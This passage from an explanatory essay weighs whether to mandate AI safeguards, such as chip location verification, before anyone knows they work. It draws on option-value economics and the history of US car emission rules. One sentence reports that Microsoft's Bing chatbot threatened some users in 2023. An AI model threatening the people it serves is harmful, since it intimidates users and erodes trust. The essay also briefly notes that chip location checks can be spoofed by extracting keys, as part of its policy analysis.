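# Making policy while a safeguard's technical feasibility is still unresolved

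## What it means not to know whether a safeguard can work

A safeguard is a technical measure for preventing, detecting or limiting a harm. Most laws that require one, such as those on seat belts or smoke alarms, were passed after engineers had built it and shown that it worked. With artificial intelligence, however, legislators and the laboratories that train AI models must often decide about a safeguard while specialists still disagree over whether it can work at all. Regulators of cars, fuels, cargo and nuclear waste faced the same problem long before, and their experience is as relevant as anything in computing.

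The Chip Security Act is a current case. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get some into China. *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (Reuters, 2025) reports that eight lawmakers from both parties proposed the bill in May 2025. It would require makers such as Nvidia to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and one of the few members of Congress who have designed chips, told Reuters that the technology was readily available, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, opposed the bill and called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). A commentary in Tech Policy Press held that real-time tracking was "simply not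 feasible at scale". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that by November 2026 negotiators were discussing the proposal as part of the annual defence bill.

### Five questions inside one

Whether a safeguard can work involves at least five questions: whether it is possible in principle, whether engineers can build it with what they know now, whether anyone can afford it at scale, whether it will hold up against someone trying to defeat it, and whether an outsider can check that it is working. The answer may be yes to some and no to others.

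Verifying a chip's location is clearly possible in principle, because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in a known place sends a chip a challenge and the correct reply comes back after *t* seconds, the chip lies within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot speed it up.

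The engineering looks manageable too. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that chipmakers could soon verify location in software alone, at fairly low cost. Advocates of the bill point to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were more hesitant about cost, describing the price of deployment as "feasible but non-trivial".

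A determined opponent can defeat a chip's location check. The chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and a smuggler who extracts that key can answer challenges from a machine beside the server while the chip runs in another country. The owner can also keep the chip offline, as many data centres do for ordinary security reasons, in which case no challenge reaches it. Whether an outsider can check the results depends more on administration than on physics. Somebody has to know where each chip ought to be, even after it has changed hands several times, so CSET recommends giving that duty to a single body and having a certified third party run the servers.

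Separating these questions resolves some of the disagreement. The IAPS researchers asked whether a chip can report its location cheaply. The Tech Policy Press commentary argues mainly that a location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or might belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. Both claims can be true, because the commentary disputes what the safeguard would achieve more than whether anyone can build it.

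A safeguard is technically feasible if it can be built to meet a stated level of performance, at a stated cost, against a stated opponent. Unless all three are specified, "feasible" has no definite meaning. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that policy writers invoke metering circuits and "kill switches" on chips without specifying any of them, and adds a fourth requirement, a timeline. The choice of opponent matters most. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced groups and nation states, and argues that chips should be required to reveal tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than to be impossible to tamper with. A device that someone could tamper with may therefore still meet the standard.

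### What each kind of evidence can show

An impossibility proof is the strongest evidence there is, provided its premises hold. For example, Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the speed of light prevents a chip in Shenzhen from answering a server in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds. A faster reply proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen only if the reply came from the chip. If someone extracts the chip's key, another device can reply in its place, and the conclusion about the chip's location can be false even though the mathematics is correct. Proofs against a safeguard also depend on assumptions, in their case about what the attacker can do and what counts as failure. Such a proof may not apply if a regulator faces a weaker attacker or would be content to stop most abuse rather than all of it.

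A successful attack refutes only the scheme it broke. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that over 100 experts guided for the governments of the AI summits, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark content as machine-made, can be forged or removed by "some modifications". They also write that "current" algorithms for machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something, can be non-robust. The words "some" and "current" leave open whether a better scheme could work. A long run of broken schemes makes the next one less likely to work, but a new idea can upset that inference. There is even less reason to infer that a scheme works because testers found no way through it. They may have had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues warn that flaws often escape such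 tests.

A working demonstration shows that a safeguard can work under the conditions tested. Ansari describes software that can distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre by its power draw, network traffic and processor use. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy with it across ten model architectures, but in data centres whose operators cooperated. No one has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises a training run as something else, and its accuracy drops when the customer spreads the run over several cloud providers. The 95% figure is therefore reliable only when no one is trying to evade detection.

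When nobody has built a safeguard yet, decision-makers rely on forecasts. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which would count the operations a chip performs, need 18 months to four years of development by the leading chip firms and then four more years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The estimate also assumes that the leading firms do the work, and legislators want to know, among other things, whether they would do it without a law requiring it.

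Engineers use the technology readiness scale to make such judgements comparable. NASA devised it, and others, including the US Department of Defense, adopted it. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the actual system has been proven in operation. Ansari groups the nine levels into four tiers and uses them to rate 20 proposed ways of governing computing hardware, taking the more cautious rating where his sources disagree.

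| Level | What engineers have achieved | Ansari's tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation of the basic principles | Speculative: a concept with no clear route to building it |
| 2–3 | A worked-out concept, then a proof of concept for its critical parts | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype |
| 4–6 | Parts that work together in the laboratory, then in realistic surroundings, then a prototype there | Near-term: needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
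| 7–9 | A prototype in its real setting, then a complete and qualified system, then a record of successful operation | Currently deployable |

Cloud providers' billing records, which already show who used how many chips for how long, are in the top tier. On-chip meters are two tiers below.

The scale is useful but easy to read too much into. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that the Department of Defense's scale suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable ways, and that an AI system at level 7 can still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale has two further gaps that matter for safeguards. It measures maturity without accounting for attackers, so a lock that has been in use for years counts as level 9 even if a new tool opens it tomorrow. It also has no level for technologies that will never work,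 so a scheme at level 2 may be at an early stage or may be impossible.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose, to simplify, that a safeguard either works or does not, and that the legislator either requires it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | It works | It does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Less harm, at the price of compliance | Wasted cost and false assurance |
| **Not required** | Preventable harm | Nothing wasted; the harm needs another remedy |

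False assurance is often the worse of the two losses in the "required" row's bad cell. Companies can absorb a useless expense, but an export official who sees every chip reporting from its approved address may license larger shipments than before. If smugglers have learned to fake the reports, the safeguard is worse than having none. Preventable harm is harder to see, because nobody can point to the law that was missing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that these predictions prompted people to look for it. If governments had treated the lack of observed damage as a reason not to look, the observations would have come later.

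If a safeguard has probability *p* of working, requiring it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, where *F* is the loss from requiring one that fails. Leaving it out has an expected loss of *pH*, where *H* is the loss from not requiring one that would have worked. Requiring it is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *F*, a chance just above one in ten is enough. Two people who agree on *p* can still disagree about whether the law should require the safeguard if they weigh the two losses differently.

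Safeguards rarely succeed or fail completely. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but to fall well short of stopping them. Whether that counts as working depends on the threshold for success, and the form of the rule determines who sets that threshold. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method open, while a design standard specifies the method. Someone who doubts whether any particular method will succeed has reason to prefer a performance standard, since it does not require choosing one. CSET similarly advises letting each responsible company choose its own way of verifying location at first. After a period of testing, the regulator could prescribe a method if it wants to.

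A performance standard needs someone who can measure the result. If an outsider cannot tell a chip that is in Singapore from one that only appears to be, a rule demanding "reliable verification" rewards whoever makes the most convincing claim. Design standards are easier to inspect but also easier to get wrong in the details. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 mixes the two. As Rehman reads it, the bill demands reliable verification and lists several acceptable mechanisms from which the Commerce Department may choose, including "periodic" site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The bill also limits the duty to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which leaves the department to decide what is feasible and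 ties its answer to the day the bill is enacted.

### The dilemma of timing

Waiting to learn more before deciding has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the dilemma as a conflict between knowledge and control, in which the conditions that favour one tend to undermine the other. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only once people have deployed them widely and built their work around them.

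Collingridge thought policymakers could still act. He recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring systems of many small units over a few very large ones, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling observe that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns ignorance about a technology's harms. With an unproven safeguard, people also don't know whether the remedy works, and the same dilemma applies because a safeguard is a technology too. A scheme for marking AI-generated images is easy to replace while it exists in one laboratory. By the time people know whether it works, every camera, phone and website may support it, which makes it hard to replace.

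The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the current form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report applies this to both risks and ways of reducing them, since evidence on both is slow to emerge. The dilemma is sharper than in Collingridge's day because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law usually takes years, and because the companies that the law would bind hold much of the evidence. Collingridge described late control as expensive and slow, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that a late intervention, even a well-informed one, may have no effect at all where harm cascades through connected systems, as it might from a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool.

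### Four answers and what divides them

People who accept everything so far still favor four different policies. Some would wait and require a safeguard only after someone has shown that it works, because keeping the choice open is valuable while knowledge grows. Some would set a legal requirement that nothing now on the market can meet, to force firms to develop the technology, because they think firms seldom build what nobody demands. Others would hold back the risky activity until the safeguard exists, so that those who want to go ahead bear the delay. And some would write conditional rules, whose duties start, change or lapse when a stated test is met.

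The arithmetic above rests on three assumptions that these camps dispute. The first is that someone can estimate *p*, which requires judging feasibility in advance with useful accuracy. The second is that *p* stays the same whatever the legislator does, although a mandate might lead to the missing engineering, a delay might lead to the missing knowledge, or neither might help. The third is that *F* and *H* are both one-off losses, when the real issue may be whether it is harder to undo a bad standard that a whole industry has built into its products or a harm that a working safeguard would have prevented.

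## The case for waiting: option value and proof before mandate

People who would wait favour a technology-following rule, which takes effect only after somebody has demonstrated technology that can meet it. They seldom think safeguards are unnecessary.

The legal case for waiting is older than concerns about AI. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a member of Los Angeles County's governing board, asked the county's lawyer, Harold Kennedy, whether it could require emission controls on cars sold there. Kennedy answered that until a satisfactory device was "perfected and available on the market", a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void", according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's chronology of early emissions law. Kennedy was advising on the law, but it would also be unfair to punish people for failing to install something that nobody sells.

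### Mandates that nobody can enforce

Ansari reaches Kennedy's conclusion on more practical grounds. He argues that legislators should not enact rules that depend on mechanisms still in need of research as if those mechanisms already existed. Nobody can enforce such rules, and the failure erodes the regulator's credibility. The right response to a missing mechanism, in his view, is to fund the research. Ansari does not explain how credibility erodes, but presumably companies that see one impossible requirement go unenforced will expect the same of the next, even if they could meet it. He also warns that false assurance can delay the development of more reliable alternatives.

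Existing law relies on abilities that regulators lack. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Self-reporting may be enough for a domestic regulator that can also inspect cloud providers' records. A treaty between rival states would need much stronger verification, and the mechanisms it would need most are the least mature.

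He therefore advises governments to delay only the requirement to use unproven mechanisms. They should base domestic rules on what already works, and start agreeing on chip registries and hardware security specifications before the harder mechanisms are ready.

The research cannot wait, because governments can impose hardware controls only while a few firms make all the most advanced chips. Ansari's estimates of when that leverage will have eroded range from about 2032 to about 2036. On the timetable he cites for on-chip meters, work begun in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034, and most of that range is too late if the 2032 estimate is right. A government that follows Ansari's advice to hold off on a mandate, but not his advice to fund the laboratories, will lose its chance to impose the controls.

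### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a broader case. Their subject is the regulation of AI as a whole, but the reasoning applies to a safeguard mandate as well as to any other rule. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the near term and meanwhile to build up the ability to regulate competently, so that good options exist when a decision falls due. The argument has four assumptions:

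1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best secure the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
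4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that starts when the need is obvious will start too late.

Winter and Bullock leave others to defend the ten-year possibility and write for readers who already accept it. Uncertainty gives those readers reason to hold off on detailed rules, but they should still do some work now because the lead time is long.

Winter and Bullock cite history as evidence that governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor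 had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, correcting the threshold would have required a new statute. Two cases do not show that prediction generally fails. Winter and Bullock also concede that some prediction is unavoidable, since their own plan depends on predicting that transformative AI may come and will have military uses.

Winter and Bullock's proposals would mainly provide information and skilled people. Companies would report sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office and publish the less sensitive ones. Winter and Bullock estimate that an American reporting rule, proposed and then abandoned by the government, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Employees who warn the government of a serious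 danger would be legally protected even if nobody had broken a law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, would get a basis in statute and more money. Britain gives its equivalent roughly ten times as much as the center gets now, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They would also fund higher government salaries, a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies, and standards for protecting models from theft.

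The proposal is radical because of the scale of its spending. Its proponents think governments should be ready to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", because even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth funding if the stakes are another industrial revolution. A sceptic might ask why the same reasoning does not justify mandating a safeguard with a 5% chance of working. The proponents answer that they worry about losing innovation much more than about spending taxpayers' money. They believe their own measures would hardly slow innovation, whereas a bad mandate could slow it a great deal.

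They also consider the worry that a regulator given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that their measures mostly gather information and give nobody the power to issue orders, and that elected bodies should oversee the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, citing the American government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic as a case in which officials appear to have abused such powers. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an agency full of experts with nothing yet to regulate will be under some pressure to find something.

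Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, also thinks that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. He wrote just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, a result he welcomed. He notes that the EU first aimed its AI Act at deployed systems, then added duties for general-purpose models, and had to adjust again when developers began improving models by letting them compute for longer on each answer. He disagrees with Winter and Bullock about the politics. Their final argument for their measures is that they are politically realistic. Leicht thinks that politicians who hear that AI is the riskiest thing ever to happen will want an equally large remedy, and that few people will champion minimal provisions.

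### The value of an open choice

In economics, option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known, compared with making it irrevocably now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it intact. They showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count it against development that a developed area cannot be restored, while a preserved one can still be developed later. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average and then picks the best-looking plan will choose the irreversible one too often.

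Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building today has a net present value of $600, and the usual rule is to build whenever that value is positive. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait even though building today would be profitable.

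A mandate works the same way. Suppose a safeguard costs 60 to install, in whatever units, and nobody can get the money back if it fails, which makes it a sunk cost. The probability that it works is 0.4. If it works, it prevents harm of 80 in each of two periods. Ignoring interest, mandating it now is worth

0.4 × (80 + 80) − 60 = 4.

Now suppose that by the end of the first period everyone will know whether it works. A legislator who waits will mandate it only if it does, paying 60 to prevent harm of 80 in the second period. Waiting is worth

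0.4 × (80 − 60) = 8.

Mandating now is better than doing nothing, and waiting is twice as good.

For the general case, write *p* for the probability that the safeguard works, *K* for the sunk cost, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the harm it would prevent in the first and second periods. Mandating now is worth *p*(*B*₁ + *B*₂) − *K*. Waiting is worth *p*(*B*₂ − *K*), as long as *B*₂ is larger than *K*, since otherwise a late mandate would not pay even for a safeguard that works. Subtracting one from the other, waiting wins when

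(1 − *p*)*K* > *pB*₁.

The left side is the expected waste that the legislator avoids by not paying for a safeguard that fails, which is 36 in the example. The right side is the expected harm that a working safeguard would have prevented in the meantime, which is 32.

Rearranging the condition shows that waiting is better than mandating now when *p* is below *K*/(*K* + *B*₁), which has the same form as the threshold *F*/(*F* + *H*) for requiring a safeguard at all. Here that value is about 0.43, and mandating now is better than doing nothing once *p* passes 0.375. Option value therefore overturns a worthwhile mandate only when *p* lies in the narrow band between 0.375 and 0.43. Below the band the mandate fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, and above it the legislator should act at once. Someone who invokes option value against a mandate is claiming, perhaps without realising it, that *p*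 lies in this band.

*B*₂ has dropped out of the condition. Even enormous harm in the second period gives no reason to mandate now, because a legislator who waits can still prevent it. This is the best defence of Winter and Bullock's position. The stakes they describe are vast but mostly lie in the future, so on their assumptions a government loses little by waiting. The defence holds only if the later mandate arrives in time, which their spending on capacity is meant to ensure. If a safeguard takes a whole period to install, as an on-chip meter might, a legislator who waits prevents no harm in either period, and *B*₂ again bears on whether to mandate now.

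### Changing one premise at a time

Small changes to the example reverse the answer. Each row below alters one premise and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Mandating now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | Waiting |
| First-period harm is 100 instead of 80 | 12 | 8 | Mandating now |
| Nobody learns anything by waiting | 4 | 0 | Mandating now |
| Only a trial costing 3 supplies the knowledge | 4 | 5 | Waiting, narrowly |
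| Half the cost is recoverable if the safeguard fails | 22 | 8 | Mandating now |

If first-period harm is 100 instead of 80, the expected harm from delay is 40, which exceeds the expected waste of 36. The harm could reach 100 if some of it is permanent. If a model that can help someone build a weapon leaks in the first period, copies will still be circulating in the second, and a late safeguard will not recall them. This lasting damage belongs in *B*₁ because only an early mandate would have prevented it. The theory does not inherently favour caution about regulation. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the irreversible act was the development, and the advice was to hold the developers back. Applying the theory to AI requires asking whether the compliance cost or the harm is harder to undo, and the answer may differ between safeguards.

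*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) describes a version of this argument among car engineers at the end of the 1960s. Charles Heinen, the director of emission control at Chrysler, declared in 1969 that the industry had done the job. He doubted that exhaust was as harmful to health as people claimed, and put the cost of developing further controls at $10 billion. In the terms above, he thought *B*₁ was small and *K* was large. Phil Myers, an engineering professor, agreed that the health evidence was inconclusive, but held that engineers had a duty to make a judgment anyway and that limits should tighten as technology improved. The two men drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, because uncertainty alone does not favor either waiting or regulating.

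If nobody learns anything by waiting, the probability in the second period is still 0.4. A mandate then would be worth 0.4 × 80 − 60 = −28, so the legislator never passes one, and waiting is worth nothing. Now suppose a period of waiting settles the question with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 8*q*, and it beats mandating now only if *q* is above one half. Anyone who proposes to wait a year should therefore be able to explain why the question is more likely than not to be settled in that time.

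Waiting alone often does not produce the missing evidence. Electricity meters already record how much power data centres draw, for example, and regulators might use the figures to spot large AI training runs. Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, would raise a false alarm. Governments will not learn that rate by waiting unless somebody runs the study. Leicht argues that watching where advanced chips go would not have revealed the coming shift to reasoning models, because the same chips serve many purposes. Watching for effects on jobs or growth is more reliable, but the effects may come all at once, when it is too late to act.

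The trial costing 3 is the simplest remedy. Waiting with a trial is worth 8 − 3 = 5, which is still better than 4, but a trial costing more than 4 would make waiting the worse choice. Ansari and Winter and Bullock defend this version of waiting, since research grants and testing institutes are ways to pay for the trial. If a legislature postpones a mandate and also cuts the testing budget, it is in the row of the table where waiting is worth nothing.

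If half the cost is recoverable, a failed mandate loses 30 instead of 60, and mandating now becomes the much better choice. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct follows from this. A company can remove a software check with an update, but a circuit in a chip stays there for the life of the chip, so the case for waiting is stronger for hardware safeguards.

### Demands for proof as a way to delay

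The arithmetic assumes that the legislator waits in good faith and that no one interferes with the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell doubt both. They argue that in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industry promoted biased science and insisted that the evidence was not yet strong enough for action. They print a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress beside a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

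A demand for proof worded like the tobacco companies' is a reason for suspicion, but the wording can't settle whether the demand is sound. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence when there was plenty, and someone who uses the same words about AI may be asking when there is little. The seventeen authors can also reply that their standard applies only to highly committal measures, which leaves room for lighter ones.

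The argument about where evidence comes from is harder to answer. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. A legislator who waits for evidence may therefore be relying on people who would be worse off if they supplied it. In the example, *q* depends partly on companies that would prefer it to be low.

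Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that ignorance can justify postponing some rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to hurry process rules, since those produce the evidence. They list 15 such duties, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. They reject the complaint that this is a slippery slope, because the information would lead to further rules only if it persuaded policymakers that they were needed.

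The list overlaps heavily with what Winter and Bullock want to fund. Both include government testing institutes, reporting duties, outside assessors and whistleblower protection. The critics of waiting and its most careful advocates therefore agree on what to do next to gather information.

The agreement does not extend to safeguards. One of the 15 duties is to label AI-generated content with metadata, watermarks and notices. It is listed as a process rule like the others, but its feasibility is still in question. A company can file an incident report without inventing anything, whereas a useful watermark has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it, and specialists disagree about whether any can.

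The tobacco comparison is also inexact here. Tobacco companies disputed that cigarettes caused the harm, whereas a legislator can be sure of a harm and still doubt the remedy. A better precedent is an industry that more or less accepted the harm but said the remedy did not exist.

### California's two-device rule

In April 1960, California passed a law requiring proof that exhaust controls worked before they became mandatory. State health officials had already recommended limits that would cut exhaust hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 60% from the level of an uncontrolled car. The act created the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to certify devices that could meet those limits. According to the board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961), the programme would apply to new cars within one year after the board had certified at least two devices, and the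 limits were not binding until then. The board weighed cost and durability as well as emissions, and promised not to certify any device without "complete assurance" that it would serve the buying public.

The weakness of the rule was that the companies it would bind were also the most likely to invent the device. If neither they nor anyone else produced one, no new car would ever need one. In the example, a company that would bear the whole cost of the safeguard and receive none of the benefit is better off if the trial never happens, because the trial costs it 3 and brings a 0.4 chance of a bill for 60, for an expected loss of 27.

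This account of the carmakers' reasoning is an inference, but it fits their conduct as Ate Up With Motor documents it. Through their trade association they had agreed in 1955 to share emission-control technology free of royalties, so each company had little to gain from inventing a device first. In 1958 the association's engineering committee wanted "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device, so that no company could win publicity from it. In March 1962 Chrysler's engineers found that they could meet California's limits with fairly cheap changes to the engine, though the cars would need more frequent tune-ups. That July the president of General Motors, answering a complaint from Hahn, observed that the board had not yet found it possible to approve any exhaust device. When Chrysler announced in November that it would test its package on production cars, other members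 privately criticised it for breaking ranks. In January 1964, with approvals close, the committee resolved that members should "adopt the goal" of delaying compliance until the 1967 models.

Other firms upset the plan. California Air Resources Board records show that two teams from outside the car industry applied for approval in February and May 1961, about a year after the act. Time's *Autos: Clearing the Air* reported that four independent manufacturers had spent some $20 million. In mid-1964 the board approved four devices, which meant the requirement would apply to the 1966 models. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* names the firms behind the devices, none of which made cars. According to the Justice Department, carmakers had called the 1966 date technologically impossible and then met it. The department alleged that they did so only because outsiders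 had developed similar devices, as Time's *Autos: Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported when the government sued the carmakers under antitrust law.

No court ruled on the allegation. The parties settled *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* in 1969, after eight months of negotiation. In later private suits, combined as *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay in developing devices was not at issue. There is good evidence that the carmakers agreed to postpone installing controls, but it is much less certain that they would have invented them sooner under another rule. Angeletti (1973), in *Transmogrification*, found that the industry put controls into mass use only when legislation was pending or in force, which suggests that the prospect of a binding date mattered.

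A defender of waiting can fairly answer that the rule worked. Cars with emission controls went on sale about five and a half years after the act, and the state never forced drivers to buy a device that had failed its tests. The promise of a market for whoever qualified also drew in inventors the carmakers did not control. But the board weakened that promise when it approved the carmakers' own systems for the 1966 models and effectively decertified the outsiders' devices, which is unlikely to have encouraged other outsiders to invest. Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, setting limits that no existing technology could meet.

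Los Angeles County also used its own car purchases to apply pressure. In January 1964, before the board had approved any exhaust device, county officials announced that they would buy Chryslers for their fleet of 4,000 vehicles only if the cars had the cleaner engine package. The next month Ford's president complained that Chrysler was playing his company for "suckers", and Ford soon began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to the county.

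## The case for forcing: mandates that require technology not yet built

California's two-device rule required exhaust controls only after someone had proved that they worked, and the carmakers best placed to prove this had reason not to. Advocates of technology-forcing mandates would impose the requirement first. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes the purpose of such mandates as making companies bear costs that their products impose on other people.

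The argument for forcing rests on companies knowing more than regulators. A carmaker's engineers run the tests, so they can judge better than any official what they could build in five years on a given budget. If a promising result would bring on an expensive rule, they will keep that judgement to themselves or never do the work needed to form it. A penalty that applies after a deadline, whether or not anyone has found a way to meet the limit, makes research cheaper than having no solution. The mandate should therefore bring out the technology if it is possible. If it is not, the mandate should at least produce evidence that capable people tried, which is a better sign of infeasibility than the failure of an industry that had no reason to succeed.

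The case for waiting assumed that the legislature could learn whether a safeguard works but could not make success more likely. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 0.4 × (80 − 60) = 8. Suppose the legislature announces today that the safeguard will be compulsory from the second period, and promises to drop the duty if nobody has managed to build it by then. If the announcement raises the chance of a working version from 0.4 to 0.6, it is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 before the cost of the extra research, so it beats waiting if that research costs less than 4. The legislature still waits to learn whether the safeguard can be built, but companies have to spend the interval finding out. The promise to drop the duty also tempts them not to try, which caused much of the trouble with the 1970 Clean Air Act.

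### Ninety per cent by 1975

Federal laws of 1965 and 1967 allowed officials to limit car exhaust only as far as existing technology permitted. The health secretary testified in 1967 that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand", according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. Congress acted on this view in the Clean Air Act Amendments of December 1970, which required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. The 1976 models had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels.

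Politics heavily influenced those figures. Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (2020), describe President Nixon calling for more aggressive laws and Senator Edmund Muskie, who had presidential ambitions, responding with still stricter demands. They cite a theory that this competition produced a stricter act than either man would have preferred.

Engineers had one promising remedy, the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a metal that helps turn leftover fuel and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers and chemical firms had been researching converters since the 1950s, according to a report for the Department of Transportation. But nobody had one that would last the 50,000 miles the law required, and the lead then added to petrol fouled the catalyst. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006)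 reports that it was not clear in 1970 how the industry would achieve the reduction. Congress left the choice of method open.

Cars at the time emitted far more than the target allowed, as limits reported in two later accounts show. Most of these limits come from the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), a record of hearings on the 1975 limits. The nitrogen oxide target comes from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

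| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Target in the 1970 Act | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |

Congress also gave the companies what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or public health, and the companies had to have made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The applicant also had to establish that effective technology would not be available in time, and a National Academy of Sciences study ordered by Congress, together with other information, must not have indicated that it would be.

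Requiring the applicant to establish its case did most to change the companies' position. A company that kept quiet about its research could put off the limits under California's rule, but had to meet them under the 1970 Act.

### Who had to prove what

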